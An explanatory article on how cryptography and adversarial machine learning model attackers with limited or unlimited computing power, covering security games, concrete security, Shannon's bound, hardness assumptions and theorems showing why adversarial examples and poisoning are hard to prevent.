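# Computationally bounded and unbounded attackers in adversarial machine learning, and how cryptographic hardness assumptions fail and are revised

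## What does it mean to limit an attacker's computing power?

Cryptography is the study of methods that keep information secret or prove where it came from. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and defences against those attacks. Researchers in both fields reason about an attacker, usually called an "adversary" in their papers, who tries to make a system fail. Their results depend on how much computing the attacker can do.

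An attacker could eventually decrypt a file encrypted with a 128-bit key, a secret string of 128 zeros and ones, by trying every possible key and checking whether readable text came out. An image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories such as "dog" or "truck", can also be attacked, because for most pictures some slight change to the pixels, often too slight for a person to see, will make it answer wrongly. A successful attack exists in both cases, but the attacker still has to find it. Nobody knows a method much better than trying keys against a good cipher, whereas the damaging change to a picture is usually easy to find. An ordinary classifier on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers, labels 94.78% of its test pictures correctly, but 0.0% after AutoAttack, a standard set of attack programs, has altered them.

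Defences improve accuracy under attack. The top model on the same leaderboard, which *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed first, classifies 93.68% of clean pictures correctly and 73.71% after AutoAttack. The second figure depends on both the model and AutoAttack, since a longer search might find changes that AutoAttack missed.

### Bounded and unbounded attackers

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and may change, and what resources they have. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats it as part of the defence, because without one, either no experiment could contradict the claim that a defence works, or almost any experiment could. An unrestricted attacker might flip bits in the model's memory or replace a picture of a dog with one of a truck, and nobody designs a classifier to withstand that. The paper divides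 a threat model into goals, knowledge and capabilities, and its discussion of capabilities is mostly about how far the attacker may alter the input. On computing time, it advises assuming an "infinitely thorough" attacker who will take as long as necessary.

A bounded attacker can perform only a stated amount of computation. An unbounded attacker can perform any amount, so it finds a key or a damaging change to a picture whenever there is one to find. No real attacker is unbounded, but the idea is useful because a guarantee against an unbounded attacker survives faster computers and better algorithms. Such guarantees are scarce. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, recall that every scheme for encrypting long messages under a short key is insecure against an unbounded attacker, and that secure encryption of this kind becomes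 feasible once the attacker's computation is limited.

The thesis *Cryptography in the Bounded-Quantum-Storage Model* (2007) uses the usual names for the two kinds of guarantee. "Computational security" means that an attack is possible but infeasible, whereas "unconditional security" means that the attacker has no way to gain the forbidden information. The thesis achieves unconditional security by limiting the attacker's memory instead of its computing power. A limit can also apply to only part of an attack. In *Keyless secrecy against bounded adversaries* (2026), the attacker first acts through a quantum circuit of limited size (roughly, a limited number of elementary operations) and then computes without limit. It may also use any amount of computation beforehand to choose the circuit.

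### Polynomial and exponential growth

Theorists usually limit the attacker to algorithms that run in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n^2 or n^3. In exponential growth, such as 2^n, n is the exponent. For n = 128, n^3 is about two million and 2^n is about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that performs a billion operations a second would take two milliseconds for n^3 operations and about 10^22 years for 2^n. Doubling n to 256 makes n^3 eight times larger and raises 2^n to about 10^77.

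Some functions, such as n^(log n), grow at a rate between polynomial and exponential. Teaching notes from UNC Greensboro class n^(log n) as inefficient, along with 2^n. They also count an algorithm that makes random choices as efficient if its expected running time is polynomial. This is why the standard limit on a bounded attacker in theoretical work is called "probabilistic polynomial time". Theorists chose this limit partly because it does not depend on the details of any machine.

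### Security games and advantage

A limit on computing means little until someone also says what the attacker has to achieve. Cryptographers do this with a game between the attacker and an honest program, the challenger. Shoup (2004), in *Sequences of Games*, gives the standard one for public-key encryption, where anyone may encrypt but only the key's owner can decrypt:

1. The challenger generates a public key and a secret key, and gives the attacker the public one.
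2. The attacker chooses two messages.
3. The challenger picks one of the two at random, encrypts it and hands over the result.
4. The attacker guesses which message it was.

Blind guessing wins half the time, so the attacker's advantage is defined as |Pr(correct guess) − 1/2|. An attacker who wins 51% of games has an advantage of 0.01. The encryption is secure if every efficient attacker's advantage is negligible. This standard is demanding because the attacker picks the messages and needs to learn only one bit. *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography* (Boneh and Shoup, 2017) also defines advantage as the difference in the attacker's behaviour between two versions of the game, which is exactly twice as large.

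Two attacks described in lecture slides from Purdue University show why the definition doesn't demand an advantage of zero. Both work in principle on any scheme with an n-bit key. The first tries every key, which succeeds but takes around 2^n steps. The second guesses a single key, which takes almost no time but succeeds only with probability 2^(−n). The definition excludes the first attack because it considers only "efficient" attackers, and it allows for the second attack's tiny chance of success by permitting a "negligible" advantage.

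A function of n is negligible if, for every constant c, it eventually drops below 1/n^c and stays there. Boneh and Shoup give 2^(−n), 2^(−√n) and n^(−log n) as examples. The function 1/n^100 is not negligible because it never drops below 1/n^101.

### Asymptotic and concrete statements

These definitions are asymptotic, so they describe what happens as n grows and guarantee nothing about any particular n. Boneh and Shoup warn that the formal definitions capture the intuition "only very crudely", as the values at n = 128 show. The negligible function 2^(−√n) is about 1 in 2,500, which is too high a chance of a successful attack for a bank to accept, while the non-negligible 1/n^100 is 2^(−700), which is too small to matter. Running times mislead in the same way. With logarithms to base 2, the "inefficient" n^(log n) is 2^49 steps, which would take one machine under a week at a billion steps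 a second. The "efficient" n^10 is 2^70 steps, which would take the same machine about 37,000 years.

A concrete security statement puts numbers on the attacker's running time and advantage. A scheme is (t, ε)-secure if no attacker that runs for t steps has an advantage greater than ε. Teaching material from George Mason University gives the example of t = 2^120 and ε = 2^(−40). An attacker who had performed 2^60 operations every second since the big bang would still have an advantage of less than one in a trillion against such a scheme. Concrete statements are more precise than asymptotic ones, but a "step" differs from one machine to another. In *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption*, Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1997) compared four definitions of secure encryption that are equivalent up to polynomial factors. They found that some are stronger than others once one measures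 how much efficiency is lost in turning an attack on one into an attack on another.

Boneh and Shoup suggest 10,000 computers running for 10 years as an upper limit on a real attacker's computing power. If each computer performs a billion operations a second, that is about 3 × 10^21 operations, or 2^71. Even if testing a 128-bit key took only one operation, the attacker could test only about one in every 10^17 possible keys.

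### Attacks on classifiers

The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attacks on machine-learning models partly by when they happen. In a poisoning attack, the attacker interferes with training, for instance by planting examples in the training data. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a trained model at test time. An adversarial example is an input altered in this way that stays close to the original but that the model gets wrong.

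The perturbation budget defines "close" by limiting how far the attacker may move the input, measured by a stated distance. Hamming distance counts the positions that differ. L2 distance is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single number in the input. For CIFAR-10, a collection of colour pictures 32 pixels square, *VanillaBench* (2026) uses two standard budgets, 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2, with brightness running from 0 to 1. These budgets permit different attacks. Shifting every value in a picture by 8/255 meets the L-infinity budget but gives an L2 distance of about 1.7, well over the L2 budget. Shifting one value by 0.5 meets the L2 budget but is about sixteen times the L-infinity budget. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues do not count an attack outside a defence's stated budget as a break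 of that defence, however informative the attack may be.

The budget also determines how many possibilities an unbounded attacker would have to search. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. If each may move up to 8 steps either way on the usual 0 to 255 scale, there are up to 17^3072 altered pictures, or about 10^3780. The encrypted file has far fewer possible keys, 3.4 × 10^38, yet the classifier is easier to break. A large search space doesn't protect a system if the attacker can tell which way to search. An attacker can do this with a classifier by using its gradient, the rate at which its error responds to each pixel, but an attacker who tries a wrong key learns nothing about how to get nearer to the right one.

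Carlini and colleagues define robustness as the worst result that any change within the budget can produce, averaged over inputs. An unbounded attacker could compute this by trying every change. In practice researchers run the best attacks they have, so a measured figure such as 73.71% is an upper bound on the model's accuracy against an unbounded attacker. Other attacks can lower that bound. RobustBench's second-ranked model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a different attack within the same budget reduced this to 73.10%. Occasionally a proof also gives a lower bound. One model on the leaderboard, which labels only 44.73% of clean pictures correctly, gets 32.64% right under AutoAttack and has a proved accuracy of at least 32.24% against every change within the budget. Unlimited computing power could therefore reduce its accuracy by at most another 0.4 percentage points.

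Garg and colleagues recast the problem as a cryptographic game. The challenger trains a classifier, draws a fresh input and gives it to the attacker with its correct label. The attacker may query the classifier before returning an altered version of the input. It wins if it changed at most b positions and the classifier gives a wrong label without flagging the input as tampered with. A parameter s limits the attacker's computing power by capping the size of its circuit; without this cap, the attacker is unbounded. The classifier is computationally robust with risk R if every attacker of polynomial size wins with probability at most R plus a negligible amount. R usually cannot be zero, because an attacker who changes nothing still wins whenever the classifier errs on the original input.

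Measured attack success rates on classifiers are far from negligible. In *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning*, Carlini (2021) borrowed a comparison from the computer scientist David Evans: cryptographers expect attacks to succeed with probability 2^(−128) and call a system broken at 2^(−127), while in machine learning the corresponding probabilities are one half and one.

### Four limits that are easy to confuse

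A threat model for a classifier can limit the attacker's computation, its knowledge of the model, the number of queries it may send, and the size of the change it may make. An attacker may have no limit on one of these and a tight limit on another.

NIST distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about the system, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing and may at most submit inputs and see outputs. Grey-box attackers fall in between. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker has full knowledge, following Kerckhoffs' principle, the old rule in cryptography that only the key should be secret. An attacker's knowledge is separate from its computing power. For example, the fast gradient sign method, one of the earliest attacks on neural networks, requires a white-box attacker but little computation, because it takes only a single step along the gradient.

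The labels can also be too coarse. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit a model's explanations of its answers, notes that a service may hide its model's parameters but return gradients with each answer. Calling the attacker "black-box" understates what they learn, but "white-box" wrongly implies that they can see the parameters. The survey separately records the attacker's goal, knowledge of the model, access to outputs and explanations, outside data and query budget.

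Some threat models count an attacker's queries but not its computation. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) concerns attackers who copy a commercial model by training their own on its answers. It counts each call to the model and each distinct prompt, but not what the attackers compute on their own machines. In *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019) name running time and number of queries as separate constraints, then build a classifier around hidden random bits that act like a key. The assumption behind their proof also sets no limit on computation. Instead, the attacker is limited by not knowing the bits and by having to send all its queries in one batch, before seeing any answers.

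The limit on what an attacker may change need not be a distance, either. In *JevBreak* (2026), the attacker is the subject of an automated decision, or anyone else who can write into the evidence. The attacker may only add text to one field of the record, such as a complaint they filed. They see only the model's answer and the probabilities, must obtain one particular wrong answer, and pay for every call.

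An attacker can sometimes get around a limit on one resource by using more of another. When Shi and colleagues wrote, attacks that follow a classifier's decision boundary needed at least 10,000 queries; by 2025, according to NIST, recent techniques typically needed fewer than 1,000. An attacker who cannot make even that many queries can train a substitute model on public data, attack the substitute with full knowledge of it, and send the result to the real target, where it often works too. According to Shi and colleagues, such attacks take between zero and ten rounds of queries.

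## Why does cryptography assume that attackers have limited time?

Encryption can withstand an attacker with unlimited time, but only if the key is at least as long as everything it will ever encrypt. Claude Shannon proved this in the 1940s. Cryptographers assume that attackers have limited time mainly because hardly anyone can manage keys that long.

### Shannon's bound

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, Shannon considered an attacker who knows how the cipher works but not the key, and who has some idea beforehand of how likely each message is. The attacker then intercepts a ciphertext, the encrypted form of a message. Secrecy is perfect if no possible ciphertext would change those probabilities.

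Perfect secrecy requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages. The receiver must be able to decrypt, so each key turns a given ciphertext into at most one message. If there are fewer keys than messages, no key turns that ciphertext into certain messages. An attacker with unlimited time can try every key and rule those messages out. Each of them had some chance of being the right one before the attacker saw the ciphertext and has none now, so secrecy is not perfect. Since there are 2^n messages of n bits, encrypting them with perfect secrecy takes at least 2^n keys, and the key must be at least n bits long.

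The Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by the same number of places, has only 26 keys. Shannon used it to encrypt English text beginning "creases to" and calculated how many decryptions remained reasonably likely after each letter. There were four after three letters, two after four letters, and only the right one after five.

A 128-bit key does better than that, but it is still too short. A one-gigabyte file is 8 billion bits long, so the attacker's list contains at most 2^128 of the 2^8,000,000,000 possible files, and almost everything on it will be gibberish. Shannon also estimated the amount of ciphertext needed to leave only one sensible decryption as the size of the key divided by the redundancy of the language, which for English is about 0.7 decimal digits per letter. A 128-bit key is equivalent to 38.5 decimal digits, so about 55 letters of encrypted English are enough to determine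 it. Perfect secrecy for the whole file would require a key of 8 billion bits, 62.5 million times as long.

The one-time pad meets Shannon's bound exactly. The sender combines each bit of the message with its own random key bit, flipping the message bit only if the key bit is 1. Exactly one key links any ciphertext to any message of the same length, so an attacker who tries every key gets a list of every possible message of that length. The sender and receiver must secretly agree on the whole key beforehand and can never reuse it. If they encrypt two messages with the same key, an attacker can combine the ciphertexts to cancel the key, which leaves the messages mixed only with each other. Shannon thought perfect secrecy was worth the trouble for "correspondence between the highest levels of command", or when there are very few possible messages, such as "yes" and "no".

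### Stretching a short key

A pseudorandom generator is an efficient program that expands a short random string, the seed, into a much longer string that no efficient attacker can tell from truly random bits. The sender can use a 128-bit key as the seed, stretch it to 8 billion bits, and combine these with the file as if they were a one-time pad. The receiver, who has the same key, can generate the same bits and decrypt the file.

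This cipher cannot have perfect secrecy, because the generator has at most 2^128 outputs and an unbounded attacker can try them all to see which one turns the ciphertext into a sensible file. Goldwasser and Micali (1984), in *Probabilistic Encryption*, replaced Shannon's requirement with one that a short key can meet. Under their definition, extracting any information about the message must be hard for an attacker with polynomially bounded resources, whatever the probabilities of the messages. The two-message guessing game described earlier expresses the same idea, because an attacker who could compute anything useful from a ciphertext could use that ability to tell some pair of messages apart.

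To show that the stretched-key cipher meets this standard, cryptographers use a reduction, a proof that any efficient attack on the cipher would yield an efficient attack on the generator. Suppose that a program A wins the two-message game against the cipher with probability 1/2 + ε, after seeing a single ciphertext. A second program, D, can use A to distinguish the generator's output from random bits:

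1. D receives a string r, which is either random or the generator's output on a random seed.
2. D runs A, which chooses two messages of equal length.
3. D picks one of the messages at random, combines it with r and gives A the result.
4. A guesses which message it was. D answers "generator" if the guess is right and "random" if it is wrong.

If r is random, A is attacking a one-time pad and guesses correctly exactly half the time, however much computing power it has. If r came from the generator, A is attacking the real cipher and guesses correctly with probability 1/2 + ε, where ε is A's advantage in the game. The probability that D answers "generator" is therefore higher by ε when r came from the generator than when r is random, and D takes barely longer to run than A. So if every efficient program's margin against the generator is negligible, every efficient attacker's advantage against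 the cipher is negligible too.

In *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security*, Bellare (1999) describes a reduction as a "wrapper" around the attacker's program. In practice, a reduction lets codebreakers concentrate on the generator, since any weakness in the cipher would reveal a weakness in the generator. Without a reduction, a design can be bad even if its components are good. For example, a design might use a block cipher, which encrypts data in fixed-size blocks, to encrypt each block separately with the same key. Identical blocks then produce identical ciphertext, which reveals patterns in the data even if the block cipher itself has no flaw. Bellare finds the term "provable security" somewhat misleading, because a reduction does not prove a scheme secure outright, and sometimes prefers "reductionist security".

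### One-way functions and signatures

The minimal assumption needed to build a pseudorandom generator is that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but that no efficient attacker can invert on random inputs with more than negligible probability. Multiplying two large random primes is a candidate, since nobody has published a fast way to recover the primes on an ordinary computer, though a large quantum computer could do it. Cryptographers know how to build a pseudorandom generator from any one-way function. The assumption is minimal because a generator that doubles the length of its seed is itself a one-way function.

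One-way functions are also enough to build digital signatures. The holder of a secret key signs a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A secure scheme guarantees that an efficient attacker cannot produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing signatures on other messages of its choice. No scheme can guarantee this against an unbounded attacker, who could try every possible signature until one passed the check.

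Public-key encryption seems to need stronger assumptions. Blum and Goldwasser proved that if a polynomial-time eavesdropper could compute any partial information about messages encrypted with their scheme, there would be a polynomial-time method for factoring numbers into primes.

### Why polynomial time?

If the limit were, say, n^3 steps, whether an attack fell within it would depend on the machine. A Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, may need about t^2 steps with one tape to do what takes t steps with several. An attack that takes n^3 steps with several tapes could therefore take about n^6 with one, which is over the limit but still polynomial.

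The product of two polynomials is also a polynomial. If an attacker takes n^2 steps and a reduction runs it n^3 times, the total is n^5 steps, which is still polynomial. A negligible chance of success likewise remains negligible after polynomially many attempts. Theorists can therefore build a pseudorandom generator from a one-way function, a cipher from the generator and a whole protocol from the cipher without setting a new limit on the attacker's time at each step.

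This convenient definition counts an n^100 algorithm as efficient, although it takes 2^700 steps at n = 128. When the algorithm is an attack, this is merely cautious, because a proof that covers all polynomial-time attackers covers many who could never finish. But the definition also accepts a cipher whose legitimate users need n^100 steps to encrypt anything. And an attack too slow to count as efficient may still be quick at n = 128, as with n^(log n) earlier, so nobody can choose a key length from a theorem about polynomial time alone.

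### Security levels

Cryptographers measure how hard a system is to break by its security level, which is n bits if the best known attack takes about 2^n operations. A cipher with n-bit keys has a level of at most n bits, because an attacker can always try every key. The level can be much lower than the key length. RSA, a public-key system that an attacker can break by factoring a large number, needs keys of about 3,072 bits to reach a level of 128 bits, because known factoring methods are far faster than trying every possible divisor.

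The Data Encryption Standard (DES), a US federal standard from 1977, has 56-bit keys, so there are 2^56 possible keys, or about 7.2 × 10^16. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine to search them. The machine took less than a year and less than $250,000 to build, and it found the key to a public challenge in 56 hours. The previous record was 39 days, set by tens of thousands of computers working together over the internet.

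EFF reported a speed of more than 88 billion keys a second. At that speed, the machine would have tried about 1.8 × 10^16 keys in 56 hours, a quarter of the total, so the search ended sooner than average. The designers' account, published by the chip company Rambus, gives a speed of more than 92 billion. At that rate a full search takes about nine days and an average one 4.5 days, the same average given in *The Current State of DES* (Dr. Dobb's Journal, 1998). The magazine put the cost at $220,000. According to Rambus, most of the money went on one-time research and design, so a second machine would have been much cheaper.

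Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. With a 128-bit key, an attacker who could test 10^18 keys a second, the speed of about 11 million of EFF's machines, would need about 10^13 years to try them all, nearly 800 times the age of the universe. Unlike Shannon's bound, however, a security level depends on the best attack anyone has found so far, so a new attack can suddenly lower it.

### Can a proof mislead about real keys?

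The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes have long criticised the way cryptographers use proofs. In *Another look at "provable security"* (2007), they argued that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics often makes papers on security confusing and misleading. In their overview *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019), they grant that proofs make authors more precise and exclude whole categories of attack. But they collect many cases in which a proof's guarantee was weaker than it looked.

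One common reason is a "tightness gap". Suppose an attack takes time T and succeeds with probability ε, and the reduction turns it into an algorithm that solves the hard problem in time T′ with probability ε′. The gap is (T′ε)/(Tε′). If it is 2^40, the proof guarantees only that attacking the scheme is at least 2^(−40) times as hard as solving the problem. If the problem has 128 bits of security, the scheme is guaranteed only 88. A machine doing 10^18 operations a second would take about ten years to do 2^88 operations, compared with 10^13 years for 2^128. An asymptotic proof can ignore this difference because it allows any polynomial gap. A large gap doesn't mean that an attack exists, and someone may later find a tighter proof, but Koblitz and Menezes argue that nobody should dismiss the gap in the meantime.

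Koblitz and Menezes give the example of the Blum-Blum-Shub generator, which repeatedly squares a number modulo N, where N is the product of two large primes, and outputs a few bits each time. An asymptotic theorem says that, if factoring is hard, the generator can safely output on the order of log log N bits per squaring. For a 768-bit N, log log N is about 9.6 in base 2, and some researchers concluded that 9 bits were safe. Koblitz and Menezes put the same values into the best available concrete versions of the theorem. One version guaranteed security only against attackers whose running time was less than a huge negative number, and the other only against attackers limited to 2 to a large negative power, which is far less than a single step.

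Bellare had already conceded part of this criticism. "Practitioners need numbers", in effect, was the argument of Bellare's 1999 article, which presented concrete security as the remedy. One of its examples is CBC MAC, a way of using a block cipher to compute a short tag that shows whether anyone has altered a message. If the attacker has seen tags on q messages of n blocks each, and the cipher's blocks are l bits long, its chance of forging a new tag is at most

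ε + (3q²n² + 1)/2^l,

where ε measures how well an attacker can tell the cipher from a random function. DES has 64-bit blocks. After about a million messages of 16 blocks, the second term is about 1 in 22,000. After about 155 million it exceeds 1, and the theorem guarantees nothing. With 128-bit blocks, the figure after a million messages is about 1 in 4 × 10^23. There is also a known attack on CBC MAC that needs about 2^(l/2) messages, or 4.3 billion for DES, so the bound is not far from the truth.

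Rogaway, in *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography*, calls it outdated to associate provable security with asymptotic analysis and inefficient designs. This fairly answers the complaint about polynomials, but people can still get the numbers wrong. In 2006 Bellare published a concrete proof for NMAC, another method of tagging messages, and concluded that it was secure for up to 2^44 queries with one common hash function and 2^60 with another. The reduction relied on a pair of messages that exists but that nobody could feasibly find, so the proof had to assume that the hash function also withstands attackers who are given such strings. Those attackers can do much better than the key-guessing attack in Bellare's calculation. When Koblitz and Menezes redid the calculation, the guarantees fell to at most 2^22 and 2^30 queries. A limit on the attacker's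 running time is incomplete unless it also includes the work of preparing whatever the attacker starts with.

### Where unlimited attackers can be kept out

Security against unbounded attackers, called information-theoretic security, is possible when the defenders have some advantage other than the attacker's lack of time. The one-time pad relies on a long shared key, and secret sharing relies on the attacker being able to reach only some of the people involved.

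Adi Shamir's 1979 secret-sharing scheme uses arithmetic that wraps around, as hours do at 12, though in this example it wraps at 11. To share the secret 7 among three people so that any two can recover it, a dealer picks a random multiplier, say 3, and hands out the values of 7 + 3x at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 2 and 5. Any two people can work out the line from their shares and find the secret, which is its value at x = 0. Even with unlimited computing power, the person holding 10 can't learn anything about the secret from that share alone, because for each of the eleven possible secrets exactly one multiplier gives 10. But each share is as large as the secret, so sharing a gigabyte among five people takes five gigabytes, and an attacker who obtains enough shares can recover the secret.

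Secure multiparty computation uses such shares to calculate a joint result from private inputs. To find their total pay, colleagues can each split their salary into shares and distribute them. Everyone adds up the shares they hold, and these sums are shares of the total. Multiplication takes more communication. Multiplying two lines gives a curve, which takes more shares to determine, so the participants have to exchange new shares to reduce the number needed.

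These protocols can withstand an unbounded attacker who controls fewer than half of the participants. If those participants may send false values as well as pool what they learn, the honest participants also need a reliable way to broadcast to everyone and must accept a tiny chance of error. Two people cannot compute most functions this way, because if one is dishonest, there is no honest majority. Each pair of participants also needs a private channel, which requires a one-time pad or a physically protected line if the eavesdropper is unbounded.

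### Assumptions without proofs

A website and a customer who have never met share no one-time pad and have no honest majority to rely on, so their security has to depend on a hardness assumption. Nobody has proved any assumption strong enough, and such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. P is the class of problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. A guessed key is easy to check against a known message and its ciphertext, so if P equalled NP, finding the key would also take only polynomial time, and one-way functions could not exist.

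Most experts believe that P ≠ NP. Croucher (2026), in *Pope Francis Saw the ‘Gates of Hell’*, cites a 2019 poll in which 88% of respondents thought so. This is hard to prove because a proof has to rule out every possible fast algorithm, and there are infinitely many, including absurd ones. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives an example for the problem of finding a large group of mutual friends in a network. An algorithm might compute a list of numbers from the network, compare the entries at two prime-numbered positions, and answer according to the difference. According to the post, as of June 2026 nobody could even prove that satisfiability, a standard NP problem about logical formulas, has no n^2 algorithm.

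In November 2026 the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP about computations that only add and multiply. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that such computations need at least 2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) steps for a certain function of an n × n table of numbers. This bound grows faster than any polynomial, but if the unstated constant in the exponent is 1, it is only about 11,000 steps at n = 128. Even a proof this strong for a real cipher would therefore reveal little about the security of real keys.

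Opinions differ on how close a proof of P ≠ NP is. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who now feels that a proof "is not far". *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a December post on Computational Complexity, advises readers not to expect AI to settle the question soon. If P = NP, an attack could still be too slow to use, since n^100 steps also counts as polynomial time. Nicky Mouha, a former NIST cryptographer, told Basu and Sabin that almost all cryptography would then be breakable in theory, "though not necessarily broken in practice".

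Proving P ≠ NP would not show that any cipher is secure. It would show that certain problems have some hard instances, but a cipher needs nearly every random key to be hard to find. The designers of the cipher QUAD supported its security with a reduction from a problem at least as hard as any in NP. Koblitz and Menezes recount that other researchers broke the cipher at one proposed size, solved the underlying problem at a second, and showed that the proof guaranteed nothing at a third.

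The evidence for hardness assumptions is therefore that capable people have tried and failed to refute them, and AI systems are now trying too. Aaronson (2026), in *Every call*, says he has specific information that AI companies will soon release a major result in theoretical codebreaking that poses no imminent danger to any system in use. He adds that it would be "astonishing" luck if every current protocol survived AI mathematicians unscathed.

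## What follows if the attacker on a classifier has unlimited computing power?

An attacker with unlimited computing power can find any error within the perturbation budget, so an input is safe only if there are no errors that close to it. Several theorems show that, for certain kinds of data, no classifier can keep its errors far from typical inputs. For a particular input, though, defenders can sometimes prove that there is no error within a given distance.

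### Errors close to almost every input

Suppose that the inputs are strings of n random bits and that a classifier gets a fraction e of all strings wrong. These strings form its error region. For any string x, let f(x) be the number of bits an attacker must flip to reach the error region. Flipping one bit of x changes f(x) by at most 1, and McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far such a function strays from its average. If a is the average of f over all strings, then for any positive b

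Pr(f ≤ a − b) ≤ exp(−2b²/n),

and the same limit applies to Pr(f ≥ a + b). The rest takes two steps:

1. Set b = a. Since f(x) is 0 exactly when x is in the error region, the left side is e. So e ≤ exp(−2a²/n), which rearranges to a ≤ √(n ln(1/e)/2).
2. Choose a small fraction d and set b = √(n ln(1/d)/2), which makes the right side equal to d. At most a fraction d of strings are then a + b or more flips from an error.

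All but a fraction d of strings therefore lie within √(n ln(1/e)/2) + √(n ln(1/d)/2) flips of an error. For n = 10,000 and e = d = 0.01, each term is about 151.7, and the total is about 303. Even if a classifier gets 99% of strings right, 99% of strings lie within 303 flips, or 3% of their bits, of an error. For comparison, two random strings of this length differ in about 5,000 places.

The argument assumes nothing about the classifier except its error rate. The distance grows only as √n, so it falls from 30% of the bits at n = 100 to 0.3% at n = 1,000,000. Better accuracy helps little. With n = 10,000, the distance is 415 flips at an error rate of one in a million, and only 818 flips at 2^(−128), the success rate that cryptographers expect of attacks.

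Suppose a classifier of 10,000-bit strings errs on exactly those with fewer than 4,884 ones, which are about 1% of the total. Nearly every random string has between 4,800 and 5,200 ones, so an attacker needs to change only a small fraction of the bits. Turning 116 ones into zeros is enough to cause an error on half of all strings, and turning 233 is enough for 99% of them. For any other error region of the same size, the same number of flips is enough for at least as many strings. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) uses this fact to show that, for any classifier with an error rate of 1% on uniformly random strings of length n, a number of flips proportional to √n raises the error rate to one half.

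### What the theorems assume about the data

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), better known as *Adversarial Spheres*, studies an artificial task. Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere the point is on. A program could do this perfectly by measuring the point's distance from the centre.

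The researchers trained a neural network on 50 million points and tested it on 20 million more, and it made no mistakes on the test points. They attacked it by following its gradient for up to 1,000 steps, staying on the same sphere so that the correct answer did not change. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart.

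Their theorem explains why such high accuracy did not help. On a sphere, an error region of a given size is farthest, on average, from a random point when it forms a single round cap. Even then, the average distance is only about Φ⁻¹(1 − e)/√n, where e is the error rate, n is the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard bell curve has a fraction p of its area. In 500 dimensions, this distance is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for an error rate of one in ten million.

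The theorem assumes that points are spread evenly over the sphere and that the classifier makes some errors. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network, whose output is a quadratic function of its input. With unlimited training data, it learned the task perfectly and had no adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that gets almost every point right, even under attack, after training on a modest amount of data. So the spheres can be classified robustly, but the classifier has to be almost perfect.

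Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument to any data with the property these examples share, called concentration of measure. Data are concentrated if, for every set containing at least half of the probability, almost all inputs are close to that set. Suppose "almost all" means more than a fraction 1 − e, where e is the probability of an error, and "close" means within a distance b. If at least half of all inputs were farther than b from every error, the inputs not within b of that half would have probability less than e. They could not include every error, so some errors would be within b of that half, which is a contradiction. More than half of all inputs are therefore within b of an error. Applying the property again shows that nearly all inputs are within about 2b of an error.

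Points drawn uniformly from a sphere, Gaussian noise in many dimensions and lists of independent values are all concentrated in this sense. Photographs may not be, because neighbouring pixels depend heavily on each other.

Training sets fit the assumption better, because researchers usually treat training examples as independent draws from one source. This gives a theorem about poisoning. Suppose a deterministic learning algorithm, trained on m random examples, misclassifies a particular picture with probability e. An attacker who knows the whole training set can raise that probability to at least 1 − d by replacing at most √(m ln(1/(ed))) examples, and every replacement can be correctly labeled. For m = 50,000 and e = d = 0.01, the limit is 679 examples, or 1.4% of the training set.

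Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result that applies even to classifiers that make no errors on unaltered data. Pictures are points in a cube, with each of their n numbers between 0 and 1. Let U be the greatest density that a class of pictures reaches anywhere in the cube, where 1 would mean that the class is spread evenly over all of it. If the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to that class, then with probability at least

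1 − U exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

a random picture from the class is either wrong already or within an L2 distance ε of a point with a different label. (This counts as an attack only if the change is too small to alter what the picture really shows.) For U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is 99.3%. A distance of 1 is short in a cube for pictures the size of CIFAR-10's, whose opposite corners are about 55 apart.

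The theorem's guarantee depends on U. Suppose instead that a class fills only a corner of the cube, where each of the 3,072 numbers can use half of its range. U is then 2^3072, and the theorem guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 26. The average distance between two random points in the whole cube is about 23, so a change of that size could replace the picture altogether.

### Are real pictures concentrated?

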